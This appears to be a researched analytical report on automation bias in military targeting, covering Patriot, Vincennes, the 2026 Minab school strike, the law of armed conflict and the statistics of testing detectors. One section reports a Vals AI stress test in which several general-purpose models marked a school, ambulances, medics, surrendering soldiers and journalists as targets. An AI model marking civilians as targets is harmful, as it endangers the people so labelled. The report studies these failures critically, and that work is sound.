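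The F/A-18 case is a warning against relying on a person's approval as a safeguard. According to Breaking Defense, the battery fired after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control of Patriot. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

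### Eleven engagements and 41,000 sorties

The Army had deployed Patriot to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 0.005%. But Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches, so 18% of them were against allied aircraft. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a very rare error makes up a large share of the engagements.

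All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, so crews who fired at a supposed ballistic missile were right nine times out of ten. The only known engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is far too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a system with a good overall record can have no record of success against one class of target.

These figures cover only launches, not all the classifications shown on the crews' displays. Crews may have rejected many other false classifications, and nobody can calculate the share they accepted without knowing how many they rejected.

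### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had correct measurements from the ship's Aegis system but acted on wrong reports from one another, whereas the crews in the Patriot cases acted on a wrong classification.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares data tapes from USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, and headed towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed. A sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and loose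 equipment around the operations room.

An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", under task-force orders covering all tracks from Iran. About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported an F-14. His IFF display had shown a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only Mode 3, which civilian aircraft use.

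The Mode 2 signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had aimed his query at the airfield, and the equipment would follow the departing airliner only if he adjusted it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The display therefore showed a real reply, but the supervisor attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

The Mode 3 reply did not reveal his mistake, because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline schedule, and the sailor reported no matching flight. The room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the flight was late.

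| | Aegis data | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3 only | Mode 2 as well |
| Type of aircraft | None given | F-14 |
| Height at about 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Height at about 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | Had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| Direction | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |

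For most of the flight, the crew read the aircraft's altitude correctly. In radio warnings, they gave it as 7,000 feet and later 10,000 feet, which matched the tapes. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. Medical experts suggested that people who were certain an F-14 was attacking them might have unconsciously rejected figures that contradicted this belief.

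Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. His large screen could not display altitude in real time, so he relied on an officer beside him for advice on air threats. That officer's console showed the altitude, but he passed on the false reports without checking it. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he considered reliable. When another officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

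The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the investigation's finding that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away.

The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, also tracked the airliner and saw it climbing. Their captain judged it was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no detectable radar signals and an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

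### Would the correct height have saved the airliner?

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered the warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. He added that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

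It is therefore certain that the crew disregarded correct data, but less certain that using it would have prevented the attack.

The Aegis data also did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The system supplied a height, a speed and a transponder code, but according to the chairman's review in the U.S. Department of Defense report, it could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Investigators could not recover the data from Rogers's and his adviser's positions, so the tapes cannot show exactly what the two men had on their displays.

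### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems can classify tracks and fire without human input, while a person monitors them and can intervene. They say the Army favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy favoured human ones.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
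|---|---|---|
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged quick firing and trust in the system | A manual that warned of faulty IFF equipment and stressed the operator's responsibility |
| Doctrine | Guidance to fight in automatic mode | Several qualified sailors involved in identifying a track |
| Interface | Modes from manual identification to automatic firing | Similar functions, which crews can switch on separately or together |
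| Default | The machine's classification and engagement decision | A human decision, even when automatic functions are available |

This comparison fits the mistakes each crew made. Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications, and people on Vincennes believed their colleagues over the numbers on their consoles. But three shootdowns are weak evidence for the explanation, especially since the comparison does not include how often either service's approach prevented an error.

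The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes fired, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It tells crews to get other units to look at a contact that gives no correct IFF reply, but to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. Following these instructions might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew was isolated, had one minute and received no reply.

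It is also unclear whether Army-style trust in the machine would have saved Flight 655. People had labelled the airliner an assumed enemy under standing orders. An automatic rule on Vincennes also applied that label, but only to tracks flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, so it did not cover the airliner. A crew that believed every figure from Aegis would still have seen an assumed enemy approaching, although they would have known that it was climbing.

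The testimony does not show that the Vincennes crew distrusted Aegis, although Kahn and colleagues call the case an example of bias against automation. The adviser trusted his colleagues' report that the aircraft's height had changed and passed it on without checking. Training him to trust Aegis more might have made no difference unless it had also taught him to check the height first.

Bad design contributed to the mistakes in both services. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* focuses on how organisations use a system, while *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. Its examples include an earlier Patriot failure, in which tracking became less precise after the system had run continuously for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

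The inquiries support this argument to some extent. The Army went to war with an IFF system that had failed in exercises and with classification criteria that were too broad for Iraq. On Vincennes, the captain's large screen did not show altitude, and the IFF query stayed on the airfield after the airliner had left. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended displaying vital data more clearly, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A clearer display would have helped a crew whether it tended to trust the machine too much or too little.

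### What applies to image detection

Accepting a wrong output and disregarding a right one can both kill people. Telling operators to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to ignore the correct altitude. It is more useful to tell operators to check the fact their decision depends on against a source that does not share the first one's error. Experiments, unlike these inquiries, can measure how often people make each mistake.

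The technical causes are less applicable to computer vision. Patriot's classification criteria were explicit, so the British board could read them and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network has no such explicit criteria, so if it mistook a bus for a launcher, investigators would have to test it on similar pictures to find the cause, and engineers might have to retrain it instead of tightening a rule.

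Most objects that an image detector marks also have no transponder. A civilian lorry cannot answer a query, so the lack of a reply is no evidence of whether it is a lawful target. But an operator with a clear picture can look at the object itself, while the Patriot crew had only a symbol and some numbers.

The Patriot and Vincennes crews also believed that something was about to hit them. A parked vehicle or a building usually poses no such immediate danger, so operators targeting one can often wait for more information. If they have only a minute to decide, the limit may come from commanders who want more targets that day and who can allow more time.

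## The Minab school strike and a later test of image-reading models

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. No published evidence shows that an object detector marked the school as a target. The strike is relevant here because US forces were using Maven in the campaign and a wrong entry on a target list apparently got past several stages of review.

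### The deaths and the official inquiry

Early reports gave higher death tolls than later ones. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Futurism reported at least 175. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) and other early accounts called the school a girls' school.

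Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties in wars, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an October update. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives Bloomberg's count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The later totals are probably more accurate, since the prosecutor accounted for every death by category and the other two roughly agree.

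The US government has published no findings. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation and that, according to an unnamed official, a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. By June, according to Airwars, the government had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site.

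In October, The Straits Times reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The public therefore knows about the investigators' findings only from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. The Ukrainian outlet Focus reported that the UN said it had sufficient grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

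### The outdated entry

The school building once stood inside the IRGC compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall appeared between the two between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

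The US target record reflected none of this. Gizmodo, citing The New York Times, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the information to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from this outdated intelligence.

Any clear image taken after 2017 would have been enough to find the mistake, because it would have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. The wall and entrances were about ten years old by the day of the strike.

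The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main targeting database. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times. If this is right, the military's problem was more a failure to get the observation into the record planners used than an inability to read the pictures.

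### Human error or over-reliance on software

The first detailed accounts attributed the strike to human error. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In his account, analysts missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to coordinates someone had given it.

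Later reporting described a larger role for software. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by The Straits Times. Focus, also citing Bloomberg, gives more detail on the over-reliance, reporting that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

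These accounts are compatible. People made the mistake and left it in the database, and others may have made an error of omission by assuming that Maven would have warned them about it.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform had included such alerts. An alert that an entry is old would apply to a great many entries, and it would not reveal that this particular building had become a school. Someone who expected Maven to find real contradictions could easily have treated it as routine, which may explain why some staff ignored the software's warnings while others relied on it to warn them.

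Officials had also weakened a check that did not depend on software. Focus reports that the Pentagon made cuts of about 90% to the teams that work to reduce civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

### Whether a detector marked the school

Bloomberg's sources described over-reliance in checking the intelligence, which does not mean that a detector picked out the school. In March, the Pentagon refused to confirm or deny that AI had played any role in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, but they have received no public answer. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

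Planners don't need a detector to find a building that is already on a target list. According to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site that it had probably listed long before. Military Times mentions the 60% accuracy figure for Maven in its article about the strike, but object recognition may have played no part in it.

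The military itself may not always be able to answer such questions. When Airwars asked about US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

### The comparison that could have caught the mistake

Albergotti writes that Central Command usually keeps planned targets like this one on a list, which military lawyers examine, and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who notices anything odd normally asks for a computer-vision check, in which software lines up satellite images from different dates, allows for changes in light and season, and marks the remaining differences. Given images of Minab from 2012 and 2025, the software should have marked a new wall, new entrances and a play area. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this check.

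The weakness of this procedure is that reviewers have to notice something odd before they ask for the comparison, which is the easiest way to notice it. A current image alone shows a walled building beside a naval base, which would look ordinary to someone whose file describes the whole site as a base.

As with Lavender, reviewers who rely on the same file can all miss the same error. A lawyer decides whether US forces may attack an IRGC base, a planner chooses a weapon that can destroy the building, and a commander decides whether the attack is worth making that day. All three can answer their own questions correctly and still approve a strike on a school, because none of them has to check whether the building still belongs to the base. An entry that has been on the list for years may even seem safer than a new one, since each reviewer can assume an earlier reviewer checked it.

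Software that writes documents from the same record can make an error in that record look better supported. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, though there is no evidence that Claude drafted one for the Minab strike.

### Could software catch human targeting errors?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can process far more information than the people who maintain target lists. He writes that a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir demonstration of software that combines several sources to identify civilians in or next to a proposed target. Since the strike, according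 to Focus, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-check intelligence and search for reasons to take a site off the target list.

A false alarm does much less harm when software is used this way than when it proposes targets. Suppose that planners have 1,000 listed sites, roughly the number of targets US forces hit on the first day, and that five have become civilian since the last proper check. Image-comparison software flags all five, along with 300 others where somebody has built a shed or moved a road. Fewer than 2% of the flags matter, but if an analyst needs half an hour to check each one, ten analysts can finish in about 15 hours, which fits within the final review. A false flag takes up half an hour of an analyst's time and perhaps delays an attack on a real base.

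That calculation assumes that commanders provide the ten analysts and act on what they find. The officials in CNN's account ignored warnings they already had, and people have more reason to ignore a system's flags when 98% of them are unimportant. The software could also make reviewers less careful. If it misses a school and reviewers assume that an unflagged site is safe to strike, they may do worse than they would have without the software.

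A text search doesn't depend on the military's own record, so it can contradict that record. It will miss a school that has no listing, and an army could protect a barracks by listing it as a school. A search result is therefore a good reason for a person to check a site again, but a poor basis for automatically removing it from the target list.

The 2019 analyst's note weakens the argument that better image software would have solved the problem, because a person had already found some of the changes the software would have found. Detecting them again would have helped only if the result had reached the database or stopped the strike. Linking the two systems might have been enough by itself.

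### The Vals AI test

A test published in November 2026 gives some reason to think that AI could plausibly mistake the school for a military target. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, asked general-purpose models to mark military targets in pictures. These models, such as Claude and GPT, can answer questions about an image and draw boxes on it. Unlike Maven's detectors, they were not built for this task. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated news report, says that the models came from eight companies. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study, gives the number of models as 14.

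For the drone scenes, the researchers built a virtual battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine, with almost 200 camera views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones. They used another model to make the pictures more realistic, and added some real drone footage. For the satellite test, they used real images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which shows children on a playground. Each model had 32 trials.

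| Model | Marked at least one target in a drone scene | Marked the Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 69% (22 of 32) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 0% |

These results are from plain requests. A third OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, also did not mark the school, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked it in 41% of trials.

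The two columns measure different things. The first shows how readily the models did the task, not their false positive rate, because a box around a tank and a box around an ambulance would both count as marking a target in a drone scene. Another NDTV article reports that in the study Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene, and that several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Albeu reports that journalists in visible press vests were also marked. A detector that made these errors would often identify a person or vehicle correctly but get its legal status wrong.

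The second column does show errors, because the school was not a lawful target. With 32 trials, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82% for Opus 5.5 and up to about 10% for each OpenAI model. These ranges apply only to repeated questions about a few pictures of one school.

A low score can also come from a model that refuses the task. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in only 6% of its satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. The older model could therefore rarely have marked the school, even if it didn't recognize the building as a school. If the 92% and the 69% cover the same trials, Opus 5.5 marked the school in about three quarters of the responses in which it marked anything.

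OpenAI's models never marked the school in response to plain requests. This is weak evidence that they recognised it as a school, because refusals were unreliable in the study and the same models marked the school in some other trials.

Vals attributes the change in Anthropic's models to a January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers say the new version drops an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 4.5 in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one document. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer questions about it.

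The satellite test does not refute Albergotti's argument, because he was writing about software that compares old and new images or searches the internet. The researchers asked the models to find military objectives in a picture, which can lead a model to mark buildings beside a base. To test his argument directly, researchers would give a model the target record, an old image and a recent one, and ask whether the record was still right. They would also include real bases that had changed, to measure how often the model raised a false alarm. But the result suggests that giving a model a recent picture is not enough, since the images Vals used already showed what the target record had left out.

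### The developers' replies and the limits of the test

Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards, widening its own testing and strengthening enforcement. A spokesperson said the uses in the study clearly broke the company's rules and that it bans users who do such things. The spokesperson added that the most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation.

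OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national security work, and was developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said it had not designed its models for these purposes. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to requests for comment. The Pentagon said it does not comment on external reports, and declined to discuss Minab because its investigation was ongoing.

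Anthropic's remark about fully autonomous weapons relates to an earlier criticism of AI companies' "red lines". *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026), co-written by a former OpenAI employee, argues that these red lines set a very low bar and, by concentrating on extreme cases such as weapons with no human involvement, divert attention from tools that help people select and validate targets. People had the final say over targets in the Iran campaign, according to the head of Central Command, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike.

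The Vals study covers commercial models, and the researchers had no access to the versions that companies adapt for government. They also left out military doctrine, legal checks and human oversight. The study involved no fielded weapons or operators, so it does not estimate how many of the false marks a person would have accepted. Someone with a map and time to check might have rejected the mark on the school, but a reviewer whose file already described the site as an IRGC base would probably have taken the mark as confirmation.

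The models are also too slow to guide a drone in real time. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate risk in using them to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train targeting systems. A small detector trained on pictures in which ambulances are labeled "target" will mark ambulances as targets. If the developers also tested its accuracy against those labels, the test would count those detections as correct.

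## What the rules require of testing and of the operator

The law of armed conflict sets duties for the people who plan and approve attacks, but leaves each country to decide how to test the software they use. No treaty requires testers to count lawful targets separately, and without that requirement a detector that marks ambulances can pass its accuracy test.

### What the law asks when a mark is doubtful

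The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about whether he is one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses, places of worship and schools. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that it is.

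The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The Red Cross regards these rules as binding on everyone by custom, but the United States long disputed the presumption of civilian status. However, the July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

The presumption helps only if someone has doubts. An operator who sees "missile, 0.9" may not have any, even in conditions like those of the Air Force test, where only about a quarter of such detections were correct. The duty to verify applies even when the operator feels certain, so it is the more useful rule for aided targeting.

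How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. When Britain ratified the protocol, it interpreted "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and few ways to check. If an officer has too little time only because his commander wants more targets that day, it is hard to argue that more checking was not feasible.

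### Should there be a maximum error rate?

No treaty specifies how sure an attacker must be, or what error rate would make a detector unlawful.

The best argument for a limit is that the law applies to each attack separately, while an error rate describes many attacks. An officer who is 95% sure of each target might reasonably approve every one, but 1,000 such approvals would include about 50 wrong ones. Hehir (2026) similarly argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that 1,000 strikes in a day could kill thousands of civilian bystanders, even though each strike may be lawful when weighed alone. Hehir works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, and wants armies to verify a system's reliability before they use it, but does not propose a figure.

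One objection is that any figure depends on what the testers count. Under a limit on the share of marks that are wrong, the same detector would pass on a front line and fail in a town. The false positive rate varies less with the base rate, but a limit on it would allow more wrongful attacks whenever the army scanned more objects. Commanders could also take a detector's approval under either limit as permission to stop checking its marks. Some critics of autonomous weapons would not accept any figure. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm.

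These are good reasons not to let an army defend a particular attack by citing its detector's error rate, but weaker reasons not to set an error limit that a system must meet before use. An army could require its crews and detectors to stay below a stated rate of wrongful approvals in stated conditions and still hold an officer responsible for each attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current public version 2023), sets no maximum error rate. It requires one senior official to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify those thresholds. According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

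The directive's glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition fits a missile that swerves into the wrong vehicle better than it fits an operator who attacks a lorry because the software wrongly marked it as a target, since he did intend to hit that lorry. The Pentagon probably means to cover such cases, because the directive's definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", but a tester who read the definition of unintended engagement literally could leave them out.

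What the directive requires depends mostly on who selects the target.

| Type of system | Does the directive apply? | Do senior officials have to review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected ("semi-autonomous") | Yes | No |
| Weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
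| Supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against incoming objects | Yes | No |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator selects what to attack. The SMASH sight and a drone that locks onto a chosen vehicle would both fit this description in American service. Patriot probably belongs in the last row.

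It is less clear whether the directive covers Maven. The directive excludes anything that is not a weapon system, but the Pentagon's dictionary counts "related equipment" as part of a weapon system, so lawyers could argue either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that in the Iran war AI was already automating steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, which are hard to fit into a policy built around the weapon itself.

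An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. If they may, nobody would review what their detectors mark as tanks during the search.

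### What it requires of testers and operators

All weapons under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must go through realistic testing against an enemy who uses countermeasures. The armed services must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests. Moving a detector from Afghanistan to the Philippines would be such a change.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, and further testing after a change. These requirements are hard to meet together. When the 18th Airborne Corps had companies retrain Maven's detectors overnight in 2022, there could not have been time to repeat a full set of tests by morning.

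The services must certify that operators have had training, and must make sure operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. The display must clearly show what the system is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. Every weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, this phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

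Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its interface and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgment over the use of force. A semi-autonomous weapon does not go through that review, although its safety may depend almost entirely on the operator. The directive never mentions automation bias and does not require anyone to measure how often operators accept false detections.

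The deputy defence secretary can waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. Web searches found no report of a new version, although the Pentagon may have issued one.

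### International texts on automation bias

Two international texts mention automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative from 2023 that nearly 60 countries supported by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

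The other is a provisional text from May 2025 by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. It calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This may be more demanding than the declaration, because an army has to measure automation bias to detect it. Training alone might satisfy the declaration, although the cadet study could not establish that training works. But the UN group deals with weapons that select their own targets, so its text may not apply to software that only suggests targets to a person.

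Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide what to do next. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported beforehand that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The ICRC wanted governments to draft rules within a year, while the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most support.

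For now, each government decides for itself how much testing is enough. On 21 November, delegates at UN talks agreed to spend two years proposing rules that may or may not be binding, NPR reports. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 128 countries will continue discussions until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "develop" instead.

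### How many clean trials prove a low error rate

Suppose that testers show a detector n objects that are not targets, and it marks none of them. If its true false positive rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound, so testers can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below it. They need about 3,000 error-free trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the detector makes any errors during the test, they need more trials.

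| False marks during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 78,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

A detector that falsely marks 1 in 10,000 non-targets has only a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a false mark, so a good detector can still fail the test. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not a very low rate for this job, since it would produce 99 false marks among the 99,000 non-targets in the earlier invented example.

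The result also holds only for the conditions of the test, because a detector can do much worse in snow or from a new angle. An army that wants to use its detector in four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two viewing angles has 24 combinations to test, which takes 72,000 trials at 3,000 each. If the testers spread 3,000 trials across all 24 combinations, each gets 125, and finding no false positives in one combination shows only that its false positive rate is below about 2.4%.

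Collecting 3,000 pictures is easy, but collecting 3,000 independent ones is much harder. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 3,000 frames of the same hillside in 100 seconds, but they are so alike that the extra frames add very little evidence. The correction for repeated errors given earlier also works here:

Effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the 3,000 frames come from 30 video clips of 100 frames each (m = 100), and errors within a clip have a correlation of 0.9 (ρ). The test is then equivalent to about 33 independent trials, so finding no false positives shows only that the false positive rate is below about 9%. Treating every frame as a separate trial would put that limit at 0.1%.

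Pictures also lose their value as tests if the developers have used them to improve the detector. If it fails on ten pictures and the developers retrain it until it passes on those ten, passing them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Testers need new pictures, preferably from places and days that the developers have not seen.

### Testing the detector and the operator together

The rate of wrongful approvals is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of false marks that operators accept, so testers could test the two separately. They could run 3,000 trials without a false positive to show that the false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, then have operators reject 30 false marks in a row to show that they accept fewer than 10%. Together, these limits give fewer than one wrongful approval for every 10,000 non-targets, apparently with about a tenth of the 30,000 trials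 that a direct test would need.

The shortcut works only if the operators' test includes the same kinds of false marks that the detector makes, at about the same rate. Operators can easily reject a box on an empty field, but a good detector makes few errors like that, and its remaining false marks may be on objects that would fool a person too. The experiments described earlier also suggest that operators check differently when false marks become more or less common, so an acceptance rate measured with one detector or threshold may be wrong for another.

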